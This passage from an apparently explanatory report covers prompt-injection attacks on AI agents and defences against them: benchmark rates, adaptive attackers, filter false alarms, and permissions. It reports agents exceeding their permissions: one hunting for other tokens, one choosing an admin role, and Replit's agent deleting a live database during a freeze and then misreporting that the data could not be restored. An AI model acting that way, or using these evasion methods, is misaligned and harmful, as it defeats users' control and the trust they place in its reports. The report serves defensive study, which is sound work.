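Other tests have found much higher rates. In a set of legal tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded 66.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6, each running in its own developer's agent software. Moving either model to OpenClaw, another agent program, changed its rate by no more than three percentage points. The choice of model therefore mattered far more here than the agent software, though the software can greatly affect an agent's performance. An open model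 called OSS-120B had a lower rate than GPT-5.2, at 30.9%, because its limited context made it miss some of the injected text. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that an agent failed to read the attack, and such an agent may also miss text it needs for its work.

The competition is now held regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds from the end of 2025 to August 2026 and a newer three-week contest with prizes for injections that work against agent software already in use. That contest should reflect real conditions better than scenarios built for a test.

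### One attempt and a hundred attempts

A rate per attempt understates the danger when the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For a 1% rate and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that single attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The formula predicts a success rate of 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If a third of the scenarios were immune to a particular attacker, no number of attempts could raise the rate above two-thirds.

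So persistence helps an attacker less than the formula implies, but it still raised the success rate from below 5% to above 60%. The effect also depends on where the agent works. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all attacks in a constrained coding environment, even after 200 attempts. In a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With additional safeguards, it was still 57.1%.

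A forger could make hundreds of attempts on a private copy of an agent and send the company only the text that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. If the copy resembled the real assistant closely enough, the company would therefore face a risk closer to one in two than one in a hundred. Participants in the competition were given the details they needed, but a forger would have to find out which model the company uses, which tools the assistant has and roughly what its instructions contain. Keeping those details private has some value, but relying on that would be unwise because suppliers and former employees may know them.

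### What the current models score

Developers now often report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, using attacks that Gray Swan collected in its competitions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July comparison. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), that comparison used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. OpenAI's September figures for GPT-6 Astra come from a set of 1,810 attacks.

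| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts, set of 1,130 attacks | The same measure, set of 1,810 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, since GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model in both, scored 20.0% on one set and 27.0% on the other. If Astra's improvement over Sol held on the smaller set, Astra would score about 6% there, still well above Opus 5, but that is a guess. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards enabled, which makes the comparison harder.

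These attacks are a fixed set that people wrote against earlier models, and nobody adapted them to the model under test. Gray Swan also gives each developer the attacks that participants used on that developer's models, so newer models may have been trained on similar texts. The results therefore show that the latest models resist known attacks far better than their predecessors did, but they are weaker evidence of how well these models would resist new ones.

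Attacks usually succeed more often in tests where the attacker adapts its texts than in tests that use a fixed list. In VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.8 system card, an automated adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on coding tasks, or 2.09% with safeguards. On Gray Swan's fixed list, single attempts against the same model succeeded 0.5% of the time. The tasks also differed, so adaptation may explain only part of the gap.

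Opus 5 did better in the browser, where professional testers had attacked its predecessor in 129 environments held out from training. The Space Lab gives an attack success rate of 3.7% for the model on its own. With extra software that scans what the model reads and reviews risky actions, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that the problem might be nearly over for browser agents. The result is impressive, but attackers don't pick situations at random, and even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero failures in 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

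The improvement has continued since July. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the new model resists injection better than Opus 5, although its system card claims only similar or better results. Anthropic also warns there that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Cheaper models are improving too. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported gains for Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. This matters for the invoice assistant because companies often choose cheap models for repetitive work. Dziemian and colleagues found that 16% of 2,679 previously successful attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

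Almost all of these numbers come from developers or tests that developers helped pay for. None of them gives the probability that a particular company will lose money, which also depends on who attacks the company and what its agent can do.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Much of this improvement probably comes from training. Developers can teach a model to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt at the top and tool results at the bottom. The training examples contain conflicts, such as a retrieved document with an instruction to do something the user never requested, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranking source.

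A paper by He and colleagues describes several versions of this training. StruQ trains the model to imitate the actions it would have taken without the injected text. SecAlign trains it to prefer responses that serve the user over those that serve the attacker. In *adversarial training*, the developer first searches for injections that work against the model and then trains the model to resist them. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red for this. Google describes a similar cycle for its office software, in which people and programs look for new attacks and engineers then strengthen the defences.

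In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. The rate for direct attacks is now 0.01%. Indirect attacks may be harder to resist because the model can't disregard all of the low-ranking text. With an invoice, for example, it has to use the amount and date while ignoring any instructions in the text.

The indirect figure fell about eighteenfold, but Astra's rate on Gray Swan's attacks, which people outside the company wrote, fell only about threefold. The first figure is for single queries and the second is for success within 15 attempts, though that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A more likely explanation is that training against GPT-Red protects best against attacks like GPT-Red's.

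Instruction ranking can also fail under repeated attack. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B, a model anyone can download, to follow such a ranking. He et al. attacked it with a program that rewrites its injections up to 248 times per task. The attacks succeeded on 37 of 40 tasks, but the tasks were chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them against another model, so 92.5% is a stress-test result rather than a typical rate. The result still shows that training gives a model a strong tendency to follow the ranking but does not guarantee that it will.

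### Marking untrusted text

Another method, *spotlighting*, needs no training. The orchestration layer puts markers around every tool result, and the system prompt instructs the model to treat anything between them as data. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines spotlighting with hardened system prompts and other measures.

Marking shows the model where text came from, which the tokens alone might not make clear. But the markers are text too, so the model has to learn or infer what they mean, and an attacker can imitate them. In tests by He and colleagues on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, marking lowered the average success rate of five fixed attacks from 33% to 29%. The rate fell from 25% to 17% for an attack that used an open instruction to disregard earlier instructions, but barely moved, from 46.2% to 45.7%, for one that imitated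 the formatting of a chat.

Repeating the user's request after each tool result, a method called sandwiching, worked better. It lowered the average attack success rate to 17%, and the agent finished nearly as many ordinary tasks as before (60.8% against 61.9%). It may help because the user's request becomes the most recent instruction in the context. For an agent that can make payments, sandwiching would be an easy addition to other controls but could not replace them, because about one attack in six still succeeded.

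### Why more training attacks gave a weaker defence

PIPETTE, which He and colleagues released in November 2026, began with an assumption behind adversarial training: if a developer's automated attacker finds more successful injections, the model trained on them should become harder to hijack.

To test this, the researchers ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. Each program trains a language model to write injections and rewards it when one works. PISmith hijacked the agent at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33.39% of the tasks and produced 4,282.

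They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested both copies against three new attacks on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a public test set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking work. One attack was a fixed text that imitated chat formatting. The other two were programs that rewrote their injections about 250 times per task. Whichever attack worked best succeeded on 47.5% of the tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

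That is 19 tasks against 11. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that the researchers picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B on them. With so few tasks, a gap of eight could plausibly be due to chance. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model imitates recorded good behaviour. In those three extra comparisons, the two collections differed by only one or two tasks, and PISmith's gave the better defence in one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a larger collection doesn't necessarily help than that it does harm.

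He and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to repetition. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, it can earn its reward by repeating it across tasks. Both programs include a component meant to encourage variety, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their program satisfied such a measure by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick may learn to resist that trick but remain vulnerable to others.

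The researchers' remedy was to reward new strategies instead of new wording. For each successful attack, a language model first writes a short explanation of how the text redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. Software turns each explanation into a list of numbers, a column of a matrix X, and then looks for a small "dictionary" D of basic strategies that can reproduce all the explanations:

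minimise ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

The matrix Γ records how much of each basic strategy every explanation contains. The first term penalises poor reproduction, and the second pushes most entries of Γ to zero, so that each explanation uses only a few strategies. When the program finds another working attack, a language model grades how well the known strategies explain it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The additional reward is

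r = Φ × (1 − ES),

where Φ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and ES is the grade. A familiar trick in new words earns almost nothing, and so does a novel text that fails.

This program collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, even more than PISmith, and gave the strongest defence in all four comparisons. With the same reinforcement learning as before, the worst result fell to 20%, or eight tasks in 40. So a large collection isn't a problem in itself. The program's strategies also explained unseen attacks better, with an average grade of about 0.60 against 0.20 for RL-Hammer's. That supports the explanation, but nobody has checked the grader against human judgement, and the collections differed in size as well as variety.

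Training by imitation gave the lowest hijack rates, down to 2.5% on Qwen3-4B, but Llama-3.1-8B finished only 30% of ordinary tasks after it, instead of 40%. With RL-Hammer's collection, it finished only 15%. Reinforcement learning usually preserved more of the agent's usefulness, but its reward was crude because an agent that ignored the forger and then gave up on the invoices scored zero, the same as one that paid the forger.

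PIPETTE's second half tries to give more precise feedback. The agent learns to make two checks before it acts: whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. The training program also scores every token *y* that the agent writes after reading an injection:

r(y) = log [ π(y | H′, z⁺) / π(y | H′, z⁻) ].

Here z⁺ is an added instruction to ignore the injection, and z⁻ is one to obey it. A positive score means the token is more likely when the agent is told to ignore the injection than when it is told to obey it. The developer can calculate the score only in training, where the injected text is known, but the agent keeps what it has learned.

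He and colleagues compared the complete system with other trained defences on the same 40 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks on which each of the two rewriting programs eventually succeeded.

| Model | Defence | Tree search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% |
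| | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in instruction ranking | 50% | 92.5% |
| | PIPETTE added | 5% | 10% |

Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both small models. The agents also remained useful after training. Of 97 ordinary tasks, each of the four models finished at most one fewer than before, and Qwen3-4B finished three more. The clearest loss was under attack, when Qwen3.6-27B completed 87.5% to 90% of the users' tasks, down from 97.5%.

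These are strong results for small open models, but the adaptive attackers were weak by current standards. They ran on a 4-billion-parameter model and had no instructions aimed at PIPETTE's two checks. Someone who knew about the checks could try to write an injection that looks like part of the user's request. A payment to a supplier would easily pass the second check, because the user asked the agent to pay suppliers.

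He and colleagues also tested PromptGuard, an external filter that discards any tool result it flags as suspicious. Under the attack that imitates chat formatting, Qwen3-4B followed the attacker's instructions in one of 420 trials with PromptGuard, six with PIPETTE and 194 with no defence. But with PromptGuard it finished the user's task in only 68 trials (16%), because the filter discarded data the agent needed along with the attack. It finished the task in 244 trials (58%) with PIPETTE and 134 (32%) with no defence.

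PromptGuard didn't reduce performance on ordinary tasks, so a developer who tried it only on clean invoices wouldn't notice the problem. If the invoice assistant's mail reader returned the whole inbox as one result, one hostile email could make the filter discard every invoice in the inbox.

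## Guardrails: what filters and rules miss, and what they block by mistake

A filter like PromptGuard, which removed data along with the attack, is one of four common kinds of guardrail. Each kind operates at a different point in the path of a request, so each uses different information.

| Guardrail | What it checks in the invoice assistant | What it decides | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
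| Input classifier | Each email, before it enters the context | Whether the text looks like an attack | What the agent will do with the text |
| Output classifier | The closing message, before the user gets it | Whether the text is harmful or gives away a secret | Payments the agent has already made |
| Fixed rule | The tool and arguments in each call | Whether the call meets a written condition | Why the agent made the call |
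| Second model | The user's request and the proposed call | Whether the user authorised the action | Anything the designers withhold, such as the email |

Input classifiers are usually small language models trained on examples of attacks and of ordinary text. They give each text a score between 0 and 1, and the orchestration layer drops or flags anything above a chosen threshold. Most classifiers score the text without the user's request as context. A genuine email about new bank details and a forged one can have the same wording, so no check of the email alone could reliably tell them apart.

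Fixed rules are ordinary code, so nothing written in an email can change them. But someone has to think of each rule in advance. A rule that allows payments only to accounts in the company's supplier table would stop a payment to the forger, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from paying a real supplier twice.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guardrail of the fourth kind. In auto mode, a setting of the coding agent Claude Code, a classifier model handles most of the approvals a user would otherwise give. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's comments, which might contain a persuasive excuse, and the tool results, which might contain an injection.

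This protects the classifier but also hides where a value came from. In the invoice assistant, such a classifier would receive both the request to pay the week's invoices and a payment to an account number, but not the source of that number.

### Why harmful actions get past a check

Sometimes a detector checks only part of the text that the agent reads. The detectors that Liu (2026) tested in *Passing the Test You Trained On* take in between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, and most ignore the rest of a longer document, which the agent would read in full. Detectors had other problems with the long papers and CVs in *LongPIBench* (2026), where two of nine missed every attack and two others flagged every harmless document.

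An action may also take a path that the check doesn't cover. To save time, Claude Code's auto mode doesn't send read-only tool calls or edits inside the project folder to its classifier. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) went through. The published counts imply that 51 of those 115 never reached the classifier, which let through 64 of the 91 it checked.

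That test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. On 52 real cases where the agent went further than the user wanted, Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. In a later test with clearly dangerous commands, the miss rate was 11%. The tests used different versions, but the spread suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on how ambiguous the authorisation is.

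A series of actions can be harmful even if each one is allowed by itself. The assistant's €5,000 limit applies to each payment, so three payments of €4,000 to the same account all pass. A limit on the daily total would catch that case, but the company has to anticipate it. Similarly, *HE-Guardrail* (2026) notes that a jailbreak's purpose may emerge over several messages, none of which reveals it alone. A guardrail that checks the whole run can catch more of these cases, if it can recognise the pattern.

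Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a model screening for injections is itself open to injection, so text that misleads the agent may also mislead the guardrail. Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier, which is a sensible response, but the agent still reads those results and may turn an injected instruction into a call that looks routine.

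### When most alarms are false

Suppose that one document in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million documents would include 100 malicious ones, of which the detector flags 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%,

or about one in 100. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless documents, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Developers who see only that test would badly misjudge how the detector will behave on a company's mail.

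*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect with detectors that examine an agent's run for signs of an attack. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, so it would score a random hijacked run above a random run that wasn't hijacked about 88% of the time. When its threshold was set to catch 80% of hijacks and 2% of runs were hijacked, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. If one run in 1,000 were hijacked, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

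The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of a harder set of harmless runs. A company whose normal work resembles an attack, such as a security firm, should therefore expect a higher false-alarm rate than a published average.

### Two filters together

A second filter seems an obvious remedy for the first one's misses. The chance that an attack gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

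If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If they both miss the same attacks, together they still miss 10%. Filters trained on similar examples will probably fall somewhere in between. An attacker who keeps only the texts that pass both filters raises the combined miss rate.

Adding filters adds false alarms if any one of them can block a document. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) ran four filters from a prompt-injection contest on 1,000 ordinary business emails. Individually, the filters flagged 0%, 4.0%, 5.0% and 5.7% of the emails, and together they flagged 10%. Independent errors would have given about 14%, so the false alarms overlapped more than chance would predict. The filters may also miss some of the same attacks, but these figures don't measure that.

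Auto mode combines its two stages the other way round, blocking an action only if both stages flag it. The first stage is fast and tuned to be cautious, and it wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The second stage reasons at more length about the flagged actions, and it reduced false alarms to 0.4%. But it also cleared some actions that the first stage had rightly flagged, which raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases. Anthropic accepted this increase because the second stage made interruptions much less frequent.

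### What filters block by mistake

Liu's test shows most clearly how false alarms affect an agent's work. Liu took simulated tasks from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which imitates customer service for a shop and an airline. He ran the tool calls that solve each task without a language model, so every result was guaranteed to be harmless. He then planted attack texts in the simulated data and ran the same calls again. He also used BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted.

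The table shows six of the fifteen detectors. The second column uses each detector's default threshold and counts a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of the task's harmless results. For the other columns, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless texts.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | Attacks caught: τ-bench | Attacks caught: BIPIA |
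|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Wolf Defender | 3% | 74% | 91% | 4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Prismor | 18% | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| PIGuard | 60% | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69% | 1% | 10% | 1% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. In one banking task, it gave the highest possible score to a message that only confirmed a password change. A company that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would have blocked three in five harmless AgentDojo tasks.

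Training data explains much of this. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu later planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks that used those 53 texts and 56% of those that used the other nine, so the earlier exposure didn't help. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent tests, was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the test attacks. A buyer should therefore test a detector on results from the company's own tools.

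These detection rates are probably higher than the detectors would achieve in real use, because Liu picked each threshold on the test data and used only fixed attacks. The false alarms don't depend on the attacker, and detectors that raised many on one agent test generally raised many on the other.

Many false alarms come from superficial cues. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that defences react to a text's position, its topic and particular words instead of its intent. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. One model, Granite, had an error rate of 1.8% with one such word and 10.6% with three, while another, LLaDA-Guard, made no errors. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a combined defence wrongly flagged about one in 18 legitimate documents, mostly because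 the text sounded like instructions. Technical documentation about system commands can sound this way, and an invoice may well contain instructions too, such as "please pay within 30 days to the account below".

False alarms add up over a long task, as errors do. If a detector has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless document, about 39% of tasks with 50 harmless documents will include at least one false alarm. The damage depends on whether the orchestration layer drops the flagged document or stops the whole task.

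Anthropic chose milder consequences for auto mode. The scanner that checks tool results adds a warning to the context and leaves the text in place. When the action classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry. If there is no user to prompt, the agent stops, which makes false alarms more disruptive.

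*Prompt Injection Defense in 2026*, from a company that sells agent monitoring, warns that developers will soon disable a check that blocks legitimate work. It recommends that a new check first record what it would have blocked, so that engineers can adjust it before it blocks anything. This is good advice, though the check doesn't protect the agent while it is only recording.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

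*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that broke 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded in over 90% of attempts against most of the defences, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests.

Four of the 12 defenses tested were filters. The attack program succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages, so a stricter threshold would also have blocked legitimate messages. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks. The program had a large advantage because it received each detector's score after every attempt. An attacker could get the same feedback by running a public detector on their own computer, but not from a company that keeps its filter's scores private.

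Results on fixed tests can be very different. That same month, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reported that a filter for tool results missed 0.47% of the attacks in AgentDojo and raised no false alarms.

Adaptive tests from 2026 gave more mixed results. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets that researchers had placed in the model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each answer before delivery, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Guarding a known secret is unusually easy for code, though, because the code can be told exactly what to look for, whereas there is no list of every sentence that could mislead an accounts clerk.

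Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, in which a language model writes a policy for the agent's tool calls and ordinary code enforces it. On AgentDojo tasks, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically to target Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues rightly call this a single small data point, since they used a weak 7-billion-parameter model and one hand-written attack template. Some attacks still got through, and any policy that lets an agent do useful work will also permit some harmful calls.

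Guardrails that use a model can also improve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on the shared attacks and a hidden set combined fell from 12% to 7%. On the hidden set, it caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. The classifier therefore improved against attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, but new attacks aimed at the strengthened version might succeed more often.

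Overall, the 2026 results support using checks in ordinary code rather than ones that depend on a model's judgement, at least where someone can write the condition down. The evidence for code-based checks is still thin, because far fewer researchers have tried to break them.

### The defense trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, offer a mathematical reason why one type of defence must fail. They consider a *wrapper*, a function *D* that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. Another function, *f*, scores how harmful the model's response to a prompt would be, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold *τ*. The theorem concerns three properties that a developer might want:

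- *D* is continuous, so that similar prompts receive similar rewrites.
- *D* preserves utility, which means it leaves every safe prompt unchanged: D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- *D* is complete, which means every rewritten prompt is safe: f(D(x)) < τ for all x.

According to the theorem, no wrapper can have all three if *f* is continuous, safe and unsafe prompts both exist, and the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece).

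To see why, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own harm score, and the threshold τ is 0.5. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 isn't below the threshold. The general proof works the same way. A continuous wrapper that leaves all safe prompts unchanged must also leave unchanged the prompts at the edge of the safe region, and a connected space always has such an edge.

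This first result guarantees only a prompt exactly at the threshold, where the response may be harmless. A second result covers prompts that are clearly unsafe. If *z* is the unchanged prompt at the edge, then *x* stays unsafe after rewriting whenever

f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) · distance(x, z).

Here *K* limits how much the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts, and *ℓ* limits how much a rewrite can change the harm score per unit of distance. Unsafe prompts therefore remain unsafe after rewriting where the harm score rises faster than the wrapper can reduce it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a steep region exists.

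Bhatt and colleagues had a computer check their proofs, which makes a logical error unlikely. But the check doesn't show that real guardrails meet the proofs' assumptions, and most of the guardrails in this section don't. For example, a filter that passes one document and drops a nearly identical one is discontinuous. In the one-dimensional case, a discontinuous wrapper that changed every number from 0.5 upwards to 0 would be complete and preserve utility.

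Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem doesn't rule out safety through training, changes to the model's design, discontinuous filters, output filters, combinations of defences or human review. In one of their experiments, they sorted prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo into a grid by how indirectly each one asked for unsafe content and how much authority it claimed. Of the 82 grid cells they filled, 66 scored as unsafe. A discontinuous wrapper, which the theorem doesn't cover, left none unsafe when it could move prompts far enough across the grid.

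They also prove a version for finite sets, which fits text better. In that version, a complete wrapper that preserves utility must map at least two different prompts to the same one. A filter that replaces every attack with the same notice does this without losing anything a user would want. So the trilemma is a sound argument against rewriting every prompt smoothly into a safe one, but it doesn't explain why filters fail in practice. The adaptive tests are a better reason to doubt filters, and so is the forged notice of new bank details, which can match an honest one word for word.

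### The case for using filters anyway

A defender may still want a filter, because most attackers aren't research teams. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. With a good detector in place, an attacker can't just copy a known attack and has to spend time finding one that passes.

A test that Anthropic commissioned suggests how much a guardrail can add. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against coding agents. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.8% when Codex's automatic reviewer was on. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But this shows little about how much auto mode adds, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models without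 auto mode or other added safeguards. The evaluators had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, not against either company's reviewer.

Whether the alarms are worth having depends on what it costs to check them. In the example with one malicious document in 10,000, the detector raises 102 alarms for each malicious document it finds. At two minutes per alarm, a clerk spends about 3.4 hours checking them, which seems a small expense next to a €5,000 loss. But if the model alone would have ignored 95% of those attacks, the clerk spends about 68 hours for each attack that would have worked. For this particular fraud, an automatic comparison with the supplier table would cost far less.

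Several flagged emails from one sender suggest more strongly than a single one that someone is probing the assistant. The company can then block the sender and review recent payments. Even a filter that caught half of all attempts would miss ten independent attempts in a row only about once in 1,000 cases. A forger could avoid this warning by practising on a private copy of the assistant, but only if the copy included a similar filter.

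## Permissions and approvals: whose authority the agent uses

If an attack gets past every filter, the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do. The invoice assistant spends the company's money, so the company has to delegate some authority to it.

### Where an agent's authority comes from

An agent usually acts through a user's login, a service account or a token. With the *user's login*, it can do whatever that user can. Agents in a web browser often work this way, because the user has already signed in to a mailbox, a calendar and perhaps a bank. If the head of accounts started the invoice assistant under her own login, the assistant could also open the salary file, and the logs would record its actions as hers.

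A *service account* belongs to a program rather than a person, so reviewers can tell from the logs which actions were the agent's. But the account often has the same authority no matter who is using the agent. A trainee who can't open the salary file might be able to get its contents from an agent that can.

A *token* is a string of characters that software presents in place of a password. Its issuer can limit it to certain actions or data, or to a short period. The safest token for the invoice assistant might cover only this week's matched orders and expire on Friday. But someone would have to work out those limits in advance, and the bank would have to offer such narrow tokens.

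### The confused deputy, check by check

A supplier is allowed to send the company an invoice but not to move its money. The assistant is allowed to do both, so anyone who writes to it could trick it into using that authority for them, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Four components check permissions between the forger's email and the resulting payment.

| Step | What the component checks | Result |
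|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | May this sender write to the accounts department? | Yes, anyone may |
| The assistant opens it | May the assistant read this inbox? | Yes |
| The model produces a payment call | May the assistant pay this amount? | Yes, up to €5,000 |
| The order reaches the bank | Does it carry the company's credentials? | Yes |

Every result is correct, but the checks after the first row cover only the authority of the assistant or the company. None of them establishes whether the person who supplied the account number is allowed to decide where the company's money goes.

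An ordinary program could record who supplied each value and apply that person's permissions. The assistant's model instead writes the account number out again in the payment call, which has no field for where the number came from.

### Permissions that add up

A *standing permission* stays in force between tasks. If it is broad, a small mistake can cause as much damage as a skilled attack, because the credentials set the maximum damage for both. The company might pay €30,000 in a normal week, but with no limit on the total, the assistant could send 100 payments of €5,000.

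Permissions can also combine to allow an action that nobody approved. Suppose the company restricts payments to accounts in its supplier table, and later lets the assistant edit that table to correct addresses. If the editing permission also covers account numbers, the assistant can add the forger's account and then pay it. One manager approved payments to known suppliers and another approved corrections to the table, but neither approved payments to strangers. Someone checking for such combinations would need to examine six pairs for four permissions and 190 pairs for 20, plus any larger combinations.

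An agent may also find authority that nobody meant to give it. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. In another internal case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude Code chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that its action classifier stopped this attempt. People can also misjudge what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that test environments believed to be isolated had live internet access.

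### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. Nothing blocked its commands, so the freeze evidently depended on the model following instructions.

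The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the earlier data, but he recovered it. When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked. That statement, like an agent's closing message, is weak evidence of what happened.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more useful explanation, that an agent working in development, where programmers try things out, had been able to delete data in production, the live system. Replit responded by automatically separating the development and production databases, improving recovery and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent. With separate databases, an agent confined to development could no longer delete live data, even if it failed to follow its instructions.

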